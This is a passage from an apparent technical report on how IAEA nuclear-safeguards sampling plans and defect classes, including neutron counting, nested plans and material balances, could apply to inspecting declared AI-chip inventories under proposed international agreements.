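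The balance is less simple when the identification probability changes gradually. The table below uses the earlier example of a store of 200 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium each. The diverter again wants 8 kilograms, and the inspectors measure 88 cans with a 5 percent random error and an alarm threshold of three standard deviations. The last column gives the chance that the inspectors recognize at least one falsified can.

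| Cans falsified | Missing from each | Recognized when measured | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | nearly 100% | 90% |
| 8 | 50% | nearly 100% | 99% |
| 20 | 20% | 84% | over 99% |
| 40 | 10% | 16% | 95% |
| 80 | 5% | 2.3% | 55% |
| 200 | 2% | 0.5% | 34% |

Taking half of the plutonium from eight cans is worse for the diverter than emptying four, because the instrument still detects a half-full can almost every time. If the diverter takes 10 percent from each can, a single measurement usually misses the defect, but so many cans are short that inspectors still detect the diversion 95 percent of the time. Spreading the diversion is better for the diverter than emptying cans only if less than about 9 percent is taken from each, which requires tampering with at least 45 cans. If all 200 cans are slightly short, the chance of detection falls to 34 percent, not so far above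 the 11 percent chance of an alarm when nothing is missing.

Inspectors can close off this option with very little work by using a more precise instrument. If 134 of the cans are each about 3 percent short, inspectors who measure three random cans with a 0.5 percent error have a 96 percent chance of detecting the shortfall. A few precise measurements are therefore enough to find many small defects, but finding a few large defects takes many measurements, which can be fairly crude.

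The table is optimistic because it assumes that the error for each can is independent. If the whole 5 percent measurement error were systematic and 80 cans were each 5 percent short, the inspectors would almost certainly select several of the short cans, but the same error would affect every reading. Either all the short cans in the sample would set off the alarm or none would, and the chance of detection would be 2.3 percent instead of 55 percent. Real errors are partly systematic and partly independent, so the true figure would lie between the two.

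Inspectors can also combine the differences using the D statistic, which scales them up from the sample to the whole stratum to estimate the total shortfall. If all 200 cans are 2 percent short, few will stand out, but the average difference will be about 2 percent. With purely random error of 5 percent per can, the average over 88 cans has an error of 0.53 percent. An alarm set at three standard deviations would then detect the loss 77 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for testing each can separately.

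This advantage also depends on keeping systematic error small. With 1 percentage point of systematic error and the total error per can still at 5 percent, the chance of detection with the D statistic drops from 77 percent to 11 percent. Measuring all 200 cans would raise it only to about 13 percent, because a small uniform shortfall looks like a slightly miscalibrated instrument, and inspectors cannot tell the two apart by taking more measurements with the same instrument.

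In one of Burr's simulated cases, with large measurement errors, separate tests of each item and the D statistic each detected the diversion 17 percent of the time when 20 of 200 items were falsified. With 40 falsified items, the detection rate fell to 6 percent for separate tests but only to 14 percent for the D statistic. *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests and the D statistic* (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2023) also describes the combined test as better at detecting bias defects. The IAEA's sampling plans at that time assumed only separate tests of each item.

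### Losses hidden in the material balance

In the diversions described so far, material leaves the containers while the operator's records stay unchanged. The IAEA calls this "diversion into D" because it shows up in operator–inspector differences and in the D statistic.

A diverter at a bulk plant who adjusts the records instead leaves no defective item for inspectors to find. The loss appears only in the material balance for the whole area:

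material unaccounted for (MUF) = opening stock + material received − material shipped − closing stock

The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF. The diverter relies on the measurement errors in all four terms to hide the gap. According to Burr and colleagues, accountants raise an alarm when MUF exceeds two to three times its standard deviation. If a plant processes a tonne of plutonium between stocktakings and the standard deviation of MUF is 0.5 percent of that, or 5 kilograms, an alarm at three standard deviations requires a gap of 15 kilograms. The loss of 8 kilograms would set it off only about 8 percent of the time. The measurements here are ten times as precise as those in the store of cans, but their errors apply to a much larger quantity.

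The diverter can also make the gap look smaller by overstating how much material went to waste or was discarded. The IAEA calls such entries "MUF tuners" if nobody has checked them.

A diverter could use both methods and take, for example, 4 kilograms from containers without changing their records and another 4 kilograms that appears as MUF. Each test would then measure only half of the loss. Inspectors can recalculate MUF using their own measurements in place of the operator's declared values, which is equivalent to subtracting D from MUF. Apart from measurement error, the result includes the full 8 kilograms however the diverter divided it. The IAEA applies statistical tests to MUF only at bulk handling facilities. At an item facility the balance should be exact, so a diverter who wants the count to agree has to leave a substitute, which inspectors can examine.

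## Verification with cheap, intermediate and precise measurements

Laboratory analysis can show that a can of plutonium oxide is 1 percent short, but someone must first open the can, take a sample and prepare it for shipping. A hand-held detector can quickly confirm that the can contains plutonium, but not how much. The IAEA therefore combines many quick checks with a few precise measurements. The number of each depends on how much an operator could remove from a can before the quicker method detected the loss.

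The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes three levels of verification. Inspectors count items and check simple properties to find gross defects. To find partial defects, they weigh items and measure radiation from outside the container, usually to within a few percent. To find bias defects, they need chemical and physical analysis, typically accurate to better than 1 percent. Nuclear Engineering International gives ranges of 1 to 10 percent for the outside measurements and 0.1 to 1 percent for laboratory analysis.

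### Counting and quick checks

Counting reveals a missing item unless the operator has put something in its place. To rule out a substitute, inspectors use a yes-or-no test that the IAEA calls an attributes test. Checking a seal is one example. If inspectors measured and sealed a can last year and the seal is still intact, they may not need to measure the can again.

Spent reactor fuel has a convenient attribute to check, because its radiation makes the surrounding water give off a blue glow called Cerenkov light. An inspector stands above the storage pool and looks straight down through a viewer that filters out most visible light and amplifies ultraviolet, so the pool lights can stay on. The water right beside the fuel rods looks bright in a real assembly, and an object without irradiated fuel lacks this pattern.

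The glow is weak in fuel that has cooled for many years or produced little energy in the reactor, and murky water can hide it. In those cases, inspectors can lower a gamma-ray detector called the spent fuel attribute tester into the pool and look for cesium-137, a fission product. They compare the reading above an assembly with the reading above the gap next to it. In one published IAEA example, the detector recorded for five minutes. The agency classifies the tester as a gross defect device.

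For cans in a dry store, inspectors can use the HM-5, a hand-held detector that identifies uranium and plutonium by the energies of their gamma rays. It can also measure uranium enrichment, so it can be used for both quick checks and more precise measurements. Gamma rays do not travel far through dense material. In the IAEA's enrichment measurement, almost all of the signal comes from the nearest 3 millimeters of uranium metal or 27.5 millimeters of uranium dioxide powder. Inspectors can therefore use the reading to determine the uranium's enrichment, but they still have to weigh the container to find out how much uranium it holds.

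### Neutron counting

Neutrons escape from a can of plutonium oxide more easily than gamma rays, so they are better for measuring the whole contents. Most of the useful neutrons come from plutonium-240, whose nuclei sometimes split on their own. One fission can release up to ten neutrons at nearly the same moment, while neutrons from other reactions arrive at random times.

A neutron coincidence counter uses this difference in timing. The inspector lowers the can into a well surrounded by detectors, and the electronics count neutrons that arrive within about 64 microseconds of each other. Some of these arrive together only by chance. The electronics estimate how many by counting neutrons that arrive about 1,000 microseconds apart, and the software subtracts that number. After some corrections, the remaining count is proportional to the amount of plutonium-240 and similar isotopes.

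Plutonium-239 typically makes up at least 60 percent of the plutonium in fuel but contributes almost nothing to this signal. Inspectors therefore need to know the mix of isotopes, which they usually check with a high-resolution gamma detector. If they relied on the operator's figures instead, the operator could in principle replace the plutonium with a smaller amount richer in plutonium-240.

One widely used model, the high level neutron coincidence counter, weighs 60 kilograms and measures cans holding 20 to 2,000 grams of plutonium. The 2-kilogram cans in the earlier example would be at the upper limit of its range. Uranium-235 rarely splits on its own, so inspectors measuring uranium add a neutron source to trigger fissions. One counter with such a source weighs 150 kilograms and sits on a wheeled cart.

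Impurities make neutron counts harder to interpret. A more elaborate counter also records groups of three neutrons, which lets inspectors calculate the plutonium mass without assuming the material is pure. For a typical mixed uranium and plutonium oxide sample containing a few hundred grams of plutonium, it counts these groups with a statistical precision of 1 to 2 percent in 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes).

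### Laboratory analysis

Destructive analysis uses up a small sample of the material. Inspectors weigh the item and take a representative sample of its contents. The sample goes to the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria, an approved laboratory in a member state, or a laboratory on site. Chemists usually dissolve it, then measure the concentration of uranium or plutonium and the proportions of the isotopes.

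The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the errors that inspectors and laboratories should be able to achieve under normal working conditions. The agency derives most of these values from its records of paired operator and inspector measurements, which go back more than 30 years. Outside specialists review the values. Each figure below is one standard deviation, with random and systematic error combined.

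| Method | Material | Target uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-held gamma detector (HM-5) | Enrichment of low enriched uranium hexafluoride in a cylinder | 6.7% |
| Neutron counter | Plutonium in a can of oxide | 1.1% |
| Neutron counter | Plutonium in clean mixed-oxide scrap | 5.4% |
| Neutron counter | Plutonium in a waste drum | 11.2% |
| Neutron counter fitted around a fuel assembly | Uranium in fresh low enriched fuel | 4.5% |
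| Portable laboratory | Uranium content of oxide powder | 0.28% |
| Laboratory electrochemistry | Plutonium content of pure compounds | 0.14% |

For plutonium oxide, taking the sample adds a random error of about 0.1 percent, which would raise the laboratory's error from 0.14 percent to about 0.17 percent. The contents of dirty scrap vary so much that sampling alone adds an error of about 10 percent, however good the chemistry. The neutron counter for impure material avoids sampling error by measuring the whole container. Its target for dirty mixed-oxide scrap is 5.1 percent, which makes this "intermediate" method more precise than the laboratory for such material.

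The portable laboratory gives precise results without the need to ship anything. Its operators dissolve about 5 grams of uranium material, then measure the solution three times for 1,000 seconds with X-rays and three times for 2,000 seconds with gamma detectors. Taken in sequence, these measurements would last two and a half hours per sample, plus preparation.

The IAEA's activity in 2009 suggests that it uses the different levels of measurement unevenly. By the IAEA's approximate figures, inspectors carried out 1,983 inspections and checked about 28,000 seals that year, while laboratories analyzed 539 samples of nuclear material, or about one for every four inspections.

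### A nested plan for 200 cans

In the earlier store of 200 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium each, the inspectors want a 90 percent chance of detecting the loss of 8 kilograms. Suppose they plan for three possibilities, in which a diverter takes everything from each falsified can, or half, or a tenth. The sample-size formula gives these numbers:

| Missing from each falsified can | Cans falsified | Cans to measure | Method needed |
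|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 88 | Quick check |
| 50% | 8 | 51 | Neutron counter |
| 10% | 40 | 12 | Laboratory |

Three separate samples would require 151 measurements. The IAEA can avoid this with a nested sampling plan, which divides one sample among two or three methods and uses as few of the most precise measurements as possible. This works because a laboratory measurement that can detect a 10 percent loss can also detect an empty can.

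The inspectors draw 88 cans at random. They randomly choose 51 of these for at least an intermediate measurement, and choose 12 of the 51 for the laboratory. So 37 cans get only a quick check, 39 go into the neutron counter, and the laboratory analyzes samples from 12. If each neutron count took 1,000 seconds, counting 39 cans would take about 11 hours, compared with about 24 hours for all 88.

The plan also works against a diverter who mixes the methods. Suppose the diverter empties two cans and takes half the plutonium from four others, which again yields 8 kilograms. The inspectors have a 31 percent chance of missing both empty cans. If they do, they have a 30 percent chance of also missing all four half-empty ones. The chance of missing all six is therefore about 9 percent, within the 10 percent limit.

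The IAEA also has an optimized plan for cases where inspectors can make only a limited number of measurements with a particular method. For items inside containers, such as fuel assemblies in baskets, inspectors can use a two-stage plan to calculate how many containers and how many items to check. None of this arithmetic is specific to plutonium, so inspectors could also use it to divide a sample of chips among cheap and expensive tests.

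### Losses just below an instrument's limit

The nested plan assumes that each method always detects the kind of loss inspectors chose it for, which leaves losses between those kinds unaccounted for. For example, the quick check may find every empty can but miss one with a little plutonium left in it, so a diverter who knows this has a good reason to leave some.

Suppose that the quick check reveals only completely empty cans, and that the neutron counter reveals every loss of 30 percent or more but none below that. The laboratory finds any loss in the table. The 88/51/12 plan then gives these results:

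| Missing from each falsified can | Cans falsified | Measurements able to reveal it | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 88 | 90% |
| 90% | 5 | 51 | 77% |
| 70% | 6 | 51 | 83% |
| 50% | 8 | 51 | 91% |
| 25% | 16 | 12 | 64% |
| 10% | 40 | 12 | 94% |

The plan meets its goal for the three losses the inspectors planned for, but not for some of the losses in between. A diverter who leaves a tenth of the plutonium in each falsified can has to falsify one more can, but makes 37 of the 88 checks useless. The plan is weakest against a loss of 25 percent, which only the 12 laboratory analyses can detect.

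To close these gaps, the inspectors should base each sample on the largest loss that the cheaper method would miss. A diverter who leaves a trace of plutonium in each can needs at least five cans to obtain 8 kilograms, so 74 cans, rather than 51, need at least a neutron measurement. One who takes just under 30 percent of the plutonium from each can needs 14, so 31 cans, rather than 12, need laboratory analysis. The total stays at 88 cans, but the laboratory has more than twice as much work.

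A more precise neutron counter would reduce that work. With the target uncertainty of 1.1 percent for clean plutonium oxide and an alarm at three standard deviations, inspectors would almost always recognize a loss of 7 percent. A diverter who took less than that from each can would have to falsify at least 58 cans, and inspectors would need only 8 laboratory analyses. For drums of waste, the uncertainty is 11.2 percent and the alarm threshold is about 34 percent, so the 30 percent limit in the example is realistic for some materials. A plan that works for one stratum can therefore be weak for another, even when inspectors use neutron counting for both.

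### Development of multi-level plans

Jonathan Sanborn of Brookhaven National Laboratory did much of the early work on this problem. Sanborn (1981), in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*, examined measurements that produce a number but are used only to decide whether an item passes. The IAEA's approximations for these cases were more conservative than necessary. Better approximations allowed smaller samples and were still conservative, and the chance of detection still depended only on the total amount falsified, regardless of how the diverter spread it among the strata.

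The paper also dealt with a less obvious form of cheating, in which an operator makes the declared values more scattered than honest measurement would, so that small falsifications look like measurement error. Planners at the time had to assume a maximum for this extra scatter, which was a problem because the operator controls it. Sanborn showed how to calculate the smallest sample that would detect the extra scatter itself.

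A later two-level plan combined a fairly large number of low-accuracy measurements with a smaller number of high-accuracy ones, and sometimes needed considerably fewer measurements than earlier methods. Sanborn's *Attributes Mode Sampling Schemes for International Material Accountancy Verification* gave proofs that the plan would achieve the desired detection probability.

Both levels had a fixed precision, but inspectors can often choose how precise a measurement will be. Franklin (1986), in *Sampling Plans in Attribute Mode with Multiple Levels of Precision*, pointed out that some instruments become more precise if they count for longer. For radiation counts, the random error typically halves when the counting time quadruples. An inspector with a little over eight hours could therefore measure 30 cans for 1,000 seconds each, or 120 cans for 250 seconds each with twice the random error.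 Franklin chose the number of levels, the precision at each level and the sample sizes together to minimize inspection time. Longer counting doesn't reduce systematic error, which limits how much this approach can improve a measurement.

Sanborn's *Multi-Level Attributes Sampling Schemes for Material Accountancy Verification* later extended the guarantee to any number of measurement methods. This suited inspectors who by then had several instruments that differed in accuracy and workload.

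*An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, focuses on the gaps between the planned losses. Its calculation first uses the ordinary formula to set the total sample size. It then treats the fraction missing from each item as the diverter's choice and finds the fraction that would require the most measurements with the more precise instrument. That number of measurements becomes the size of the second-level sample, and the rest of the sample gets the cheaper measurement. An instrument will miss losses smaller than about one standard deviation of its error, so if those losses matter, the planner repeats the calculation for a third level.

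Lu and colleagues assumed that measurement errors are systematic, though they also worked through the case of random errors. Their assumption is the more cautious one and can make a large difference to the number of cans inspectors must check. Suppose the quick check recognizes an empty can 95 percent of the time. If its errors are independent from can to can, the inspectors need to check about 93 cans instead of 88. If the errors are entirely shared, the check either works on all the empty cans in the sample or fails on all of them, and the inspectors need to check 105. If the errors are shared and the check works less than 90 percent of the time, even checking all 200 cans would not give a 90 percent chance of detection, so the inspectors would have to use a better instrument.

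The 88/51/12 plan has the same problem if the neutron counter has a 10 percent error and an alarm set at 30 percent. A diverter could take 20 percent from each of 20 cans. The chance of detection is about 86 percent if the errors are independent and 77 percent if they are shared, both below the plan's goal.

### Testing the whole stratum

All these plans judge each can separately, whereas the D statistic estimates the shortfall of the whole stratum. In *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests*, Krieger, Bevill and colleagues studied how much adding the D statistic to item-by-item tests increases the chance of detection, and whether it lets inspectors measure fewer items and still reach the required level. The D statistic needs no extra measurements, so any improvement would take very little extra work.

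In the earlier case of 200 cans that are each 2 percent short, inspectors using the D statistic would need to measure only 42 cans, instead of 88, to match the 34 percent chance of detection from item-by-item tests, and they would get far fewer false alarms. However, a sample of 42 would have only a 61 percent chance of including one of four empty cans, and no statistical test can detect an empty can outside the sample. The D statistic can therefore reduce the number of precise measurements, but inspectors would still have to check 88 cans in total.

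### Evidence on achieved detection

Researchers have mostly used models to study how well these plans perform. In 2021 a team from the IAEA, Brookhaven, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the University of Massachusetts Lowell published *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation*. The team simulated diversions of between zero and two significant quantities and estimated how often inspectors would detect them. For each stratum, they entered the number of items, the amount of nuclear material, the number of measurements at each level and realistic measurement errors. When they used the same assumptions as the IAEA's existing models, the results agreed.

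The team then ran the simulation without the standard assumption that the diverter takes the same amount from every falsified item. The effectiveness of partial defect measurements turned out to be much more complicated than in the standard calculations. This is a reason for caution about tables like the ones above, which all assume equal losses.

The simulation team also tested whether a bell curve describes instrument performance well. They used an HM-5 to repeatedly measure the enrichment of research reactor fuel elements, which consist of parallel plates, while removing plates. They fitted other curves to the results, including one with a sharp step, and compared the resulting detection probabilities with those from the usual bell-curve model. They concluded that the comparison could help make inspections more effective. An enrichment reading depends mostly on the material nearest the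 detector, so it may well respond unevenly as plates are removed.

*Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation* (Reardon, Mullen and Harms, 1981) found that even a well-designed inspection plan can fail because of where inspectors make their measurements. The study modeled plants that turn low enriched uranium into reactor fuel, with outputs of 200, 400 and 600 tons a year. The inspectors wanted a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of 75 kilograms of uranium-235, contained in 2,500 kilograms of uranium. The most promising strategy combined precise measurements of some fuel pellets before workers loaded them into rods, radiation measurements of finished rods, and simple checks of complete assemblies.

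For gross defects, this strategy could reach the goal at every stage if there were enough inspectors. Inspectors who sampled at random could also detect smaller defects if the diverter took the material before the pellets went into the rods, though the probability of detection might fall short of 95 percent. After that point, they probably could not detect partial or bias defects without additional measures such as surveillance.

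The reason seems to be that inspectors lose access to the pellets. Reardon and colleagues assumed that inspectors could sample and analyze loose pellets with a random error of 0.12 percent and a systematic error of about 0.1 percent. For finished rods, inspectors had to rely on radiation measurements, with random and systematic errors of 1 percent each.

When the diverter also hid part of the loss in the plant's overall material balance, the probability of detection was usually below the planned level unless the plant was small or the measurements were very good. At the 200-ton plant with the smaller inventory, the material balance had a standard deviation of about 600 kilograms, so a loss of 2,500 kilograms would be easy to detect. At the 600-ton plant, the standard deviation was about 1,800 kilograms, and a test of the balance alone, with a 5 percent false alarm rate, would detect the same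 loss only about 40 percent of the time. More than doubling the inventory made little difference, because most of the error came from the fuel passing through the plant during the year.

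## What counts as a defect in a declared chip inventory

When inspectors compare a data center with its declaration, they might find discrepancies that seem to match the IAEA's three defect classes. A missing accelerator, or a dummy in its place, would be a gross defect. A slower, lower-grade chip passed off as the declared model would be a partial defect, because some of the declared computing power is still there. The right chip listed with a slightly wrong performance figure would be a bias defect.

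No published proposal for chip inspections appears to make this match. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, comes close by looking for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. The paper's counterpart to the IAEA's itemized list is a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report" covering chips, ordinary processors, server boards, memory, storage, networking and cooling. Krawec rates the report's feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand one, and discusses what operators should list but not how to classify a false entry. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, draws a different lesson from the IAEA, that verification hardware should make tampering evident even if it cannot prevent it. Baker's inspections look for chips that an operator has removed, hidden or tampered with, but don't classify cases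 by how much is missing. The match and the hypothetical cases that test it are therefore inferences from the IAEA's definitions.

### Accelerators or servers as items

Suppose someone removes two accelerators from a server that should hold eight. If the accelerator is the item, there are two gross defects. If the server is the item, there is one partial defect, with 25 percent missing. If the item is a rack system of 72 accelerators, losing two removes less than 3 percent and looks like a bias defect. At a nuclear plant, the defect class similarly depends on whether the item is a fuel rod or a fuel assembly.

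The choice of item also changes how many defects there are to find. A diverter who wants 100 accelerators could empty 13 servers or take one accelerator from each of 100 servers. If servers are the items, planners would have to allow for both strategies and any mix of the two, and choose a test for each. An inspector who read only the serial number on the outside of each server would pass all 100 in the second case. If accelerators are the items, there are 100 gross defects with either strategy.

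Existing proposals mostly favor the accelerator as the inventory item. Baker would sample chip identifiers, and the register in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty lists them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and review the records for each rack. The accelerator also seems the better choice because it is the smallest unit that a diverter can use elsewhere. Inspectors may still have to open a server to reach it. They could then treat the server as a container, and the IAEA already has two-stage sampling plans for items in containers.

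A list of accelerators omits the connections between chips, which the register in the draft treaty also covers. These connections affect how well the chips can work together on one training run. An operator could install faster links without changing any accelerator, so inspectors would need to check the connections separately, treating the server or the whole cluster as the item.

### Diverted chips and lost computing power

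A diverter who takes half the plutonium from a can holding 2 kilograms of plutonium gains 1 kilogram. An H100 can only be taken whole, so if the diverter replaces one with a chip half as fast, the site loses half an H100's worth of computing power but the diverter gains a full H100.

This removes a trade-off that helps nuclear inspectors. In the store of 200 cans, a diverter who took only a tenth of the plutonium from any one can had to tamper with 40 cans instead of 4. Each defect was harder to recognize, but a sample was more likely to include one. With chips, a better substitute makes each defect harder to recognize without forcing the diverter to falsify more chips. The table shows a diverter who wants 100 H100s. The last column gives the number of falsified chips that planners would expect if they treated the swap like a partly emptied can and counted only what the site had lost.

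| Speed of the substitute | H100s diverted | Loss at the site, in H100s | Falsified chips expected by the nuclear method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (a dummy) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Half | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| 90 percent | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |

Planners who expected 1,000 falsified chips when there were only 100 would draw far too small a sample.

How much the diverter gains depends on where the substitutes came from. If they were half-speed chips that anyone may buy and the agreement does not limit, the diverter's secret stock grows by 100 H100s. If they came from a secret data center, that data center receives 100 H100s but gives up the computing power of 50, so its net gain is 50, the same amount the declared site lost. If the substitutes were undeclared H100s, the swap changes only the serial numbers. Counting diverted chips can therefore overstate the gain, while counting the computing power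 lost at the declared site can understate it.

The count of diverted chips is the safer basis for choosing a sample size, because it implies fewer defects and so requires a larger sample. It also suits rules about who may hold a particular chip model, such as export controls. If inspectors measured performance across the site and added up the differences, as the D statistic does for plutonium, they would find the net loss. If the substitutes ran at 90 percent of the declared speed, this total would be only a tenth of the performance diverted.

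Nuclear safeguards partly share this problem. Suppose an operator replaces 10 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium with 10 kilograms enriched to 19 percent. The container has lost 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235, but the diverter has gained 9 kilograms, in a form much closer to weapons use. However, a nuclear diverter can also take some of the material and leave the rest. With chips, every diversion that leaves some computing power in the slot is a swap of this kind.

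Substitution also doesn't fit neatly into the partial class, because the size of the defect depends on how good a substitute the diverter can afford. A substitute with 5 percent of the declared speed is a gross defect, because most of the computing power is missing, while one with 97 percent is a bias defect.

### Chips declared weaker than they are

The IAEA's general definition of a defect covers a difference in either direction between the declared and actual amounts of material, but all three defect classes describe missing material. This makes sense for plutonium, where the concern is that someone has removed it. A chip can also be more powerful than declared, in which case the extra capacity is in a chip that inspectors have counted and whose serial number matches the list.

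An operator might understate a chip's capabilities to keep a cluster below a threshold. The draft treaty applies to clusters with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s, and Scher and colleagues give three eight-chip H100 servers in one building as an example. If the operator declared those 24 chips at 60 percent of their true speed, they would count as 14.4 H100s. The operator would also have to understate their memory, from 80 gigabytes each to 53 or less, because the limit for the cluster is 1,280 gigabytes. The cluster would then appear exempt, and the operator could keep it outside the declared facilities.

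Understating chip speed could also hide work at a site that inspectors do visit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a record of what its chips have done. Once inspectors have verified the record, the operator can argue that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. But if the chips were twice as fast as declared, they would finish the recorded work in half the time, and a data center that looked fully occupied would be free for half the year.

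Someone who steals less nuclear material from each can must steal from more cans to get the same total, and the same trade-off applies to understating chips' speed. An H100 declared at half its true speed hides half a chip's worth of computing power, so hiding the equivalent of 100 H100s takes 200 false entries. If the declared speed is 90 percent of the true speed, it takes 1,000.

To catch understatement, inspectors would need a two-sided test, which detects measurements well above the declared value as well as well below it. If an H100 has a declared speed of 600 trillion operations per second and inspectors measure 989, the relative difference d is about minus 65 percent. A one-sided test that raises an alarm only when d is well above zero would miss this. The IAEA describes both kinds of test. The two-sided test causes more false alarms. With a threshold of three standard deviations,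 it flags an accurate declaration 0.27 percent of the time, compared with 0.13 percent for a one-sided test. Over 88 independent measurements, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 11 to 21 percent.

Overstating an inventory can also help an operator cheat, even when no chips have been removed. An operator that declares computing power equal to 1,000 H100s but has only 900 could later add 100 more from an undeclared source without seeming to exceed the declared total. Inspectors should therefore treat a shortfall at the first inspection as a defect too, even if the operator plausibly says that nothing has gone missing.

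### One figure for a whole model

Each can of plutonium has its own declared weight, so inspectors who find one false weight learn little about the next can. A chip's declared speed usually comes from the manufacturer's specification, which is the same for every unit of the model, so an error in that figure makes every entry for the model wrong. At a site with 10,000 chips of one model, a figure that was 5 percent too low would hide the equivalent of 500 chips, and inspectors would not have to search for a few false entries among correct ones.

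Any chip the inspectors pick will then be defective, so detection depends entirely on whether they can recognize the error. A single careful measurement could reveal it, but a poorly calibrated test might miss it even if repeated a thousand times. The IAEA's definitions can accommodate this case because they cover defects in a batch as well as in a single item. However, the chips of one model form a very large batch, which may be spread over many sites and several countries.

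It would make more sense to check such a figure once, before the chips spread. Scher and Thiergart suggest something similar for chips with built-in verification features, in which international experts would evaluate the design and then confirm that a few randomly selected chips from the factory match it. US export controls also provide a precedent. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), in effect since January 15, one condition for certain chip exports to China is that an independent party in the United States tests the product to verify its performance specifications.

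Confirming a chip's model does not establish how fast that particular unit runs. An operator may run some chips below full speed to save power, in which case inspectors would measure less than an accurate specification states. The declaration therefore has to state whether a figure describes the most a chip can do or what it does in its current settings. Even the maximum needs careful definition. NVIDIA builds 144 processing blocks into each H100 but sells the chip with 132 of them active, so that a flaw in one block does not ruin the chip. The 12 inactive blocks should not count as hidden capacity if the operator cannot turn them on.

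Chips also have several specifications that matter, whereas inspectors usually judge a can of plutonium by one quantity. The draft treaty combines speed and number format in a single score, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or 15,824. The score leaves out memory, so a chip with its full declared speed but half its declared memory has no defect when judged by the score and a partial defect when judged by memory. Inspectors would need a separate threshold for each specification that the agreement limits.

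### Broken, spare and idle chips

Unlike plutonium, a chip can stop working. A failed chip may be in the right slot with the right serial number but have no computing power, and a performance test would record it as a gross defect. But the draft treaty counts broken chips as working ones, so a dead chip would match the list, and only its absence would be a violation.

Repairs cause a different mismatch, because the replacement chip has a new serial number. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff physically replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 accelerators would replace about 11 in the 90 days between updates of the draft treaty's register. If inspectors drew 500 chips at random just before an update, they would have a 43 percent chance of picking at least one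 replacement. A plan that fails the whole stratum after a single defect would fail many honest operators.

The number of mismatches could be much higher than that. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites IBM's experience that 2 to 5 percent of hardware fails each month, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.45 percent, because a failure does not always lead to a new GPU, but they suggest that a large site will often have hardware away for repair. An operator who promptly sent a chip away for repair could break the draft treaty's 14-day notice rule without hiding anything.

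Other chips work but aren't in use. Operators keep spare servers to replace failed ones, and *AIReSim* (2026) describes a simulator that can estimate how many spares a cluster needs for a given failure rate and recovery time. Inspectors could use such estimates to judge whether a large stock of idle machines is plausible. Machines that an operator has taken out of service are harder to judge. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 GPUs, notes that operators exclude servers from large jobs because of confirmed faults, poor performance or caution, so a list of excluded servers can include working ones. The study also cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes, so some machines at a site that size would be out of service whenever inspectors arrived.

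The records can also cause mismatches. US export filings show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many are on site today, and Avellar and Grunewald note that the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Inspectors who relied on the filings would find a discrepancy wherever an operator had lawfully moved or replaced a chip. Allowing a margin for measurement error would not resolve these discrepancies, because a serial number either matches or doesn't. The IAEA likewise keeps transcription mistakes out of its estimates of measurement error.

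A declaration could prevent many of these problems by giving each chip's status (in use, spare, broken or away for repair) and the date it last changed. Inspectors could then ask the operator about an unexplained serial number and count it as a defect only if the repair records did not account for it. Tolerating a normal number of mismatches would be riskier. If inspectors let 11 pass every 90 days without asking for records, a diverter could use that allowance to remove about 45 chips a year, nearly three times the size of the largest cluster that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

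### How far the three classes fit

The gross defect carries over well to AI chips. If each accelerator counts as one item and there are clear rules for broken and replaced chips, a missing or dummy chip is much like a missing or empty can in a nuclear inventory. The IAEA's basic formula then applies directly, with M and x measured in computing power or in number of chips.

The concept of a partial defect carries over to chips in one respect, since it still describes a falsification that passes a quick check but fails a better one. Testing the chips may reveal a substitute that counting them would miss. But an inspector can no longer infer from the share of missing computing power how many chips the diverter had to falsify.

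Of the IAEA's defect classes, the bias defect fits chips worst. A misreported specification can be wrong by 3 percent or by half, in either direction, for one unit or for the whole model. The part that still applies is that small errors require precise measurement. The table gives the number of false entries that would account for a gain of 100 H100s' worth of computing power. Where chips have left the site, it counts the diverted chips.

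| Falsification | Nearest nuclear class | False entries |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or dummy chip | Gross defect | 100 |
| Slower substitute | Gross, partial or bias defect, depending on its speed | 100 at any speed |
| Some chips declared at half their true speed | None, because nothing is missing | 200 |
| False figure for a whole model | Defect in a batch | Every unit of the model |

Tampering does not appear in the table because it can leave a chip's computing power unchanged. Under Baker's hypothetical treaty, every advanced chip must keep certain design features, which could include mechanisms for verifying how people use it. A chip with such a mechanism disabled could be present, correctly labeled and as fast as declared. Inspectors could still find it by attribute sampling, which only requires that each item pass or fail, but the share of material missing would not measure how serious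 the defect was.

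## Missing accelerators and dummy servers

To rule out a gross defect, an inspector has to establish that an accelerator is present, real, and the unit on the list. Without the identity check, an operator with two sites could truck a working server from one to the other and present it at both. The gross-defect check also has to be quick and easy, because inspectors will repeat it more often than any other.

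### Five checks on a server

Suppose a site declares 500 servers, each with eight accelerators. Some of the servers are running in racks and others are boxed in a storeroom. The table compares five checks that inspectors could make there. The entries are inferred from how servers are built, not taken from a published standard.

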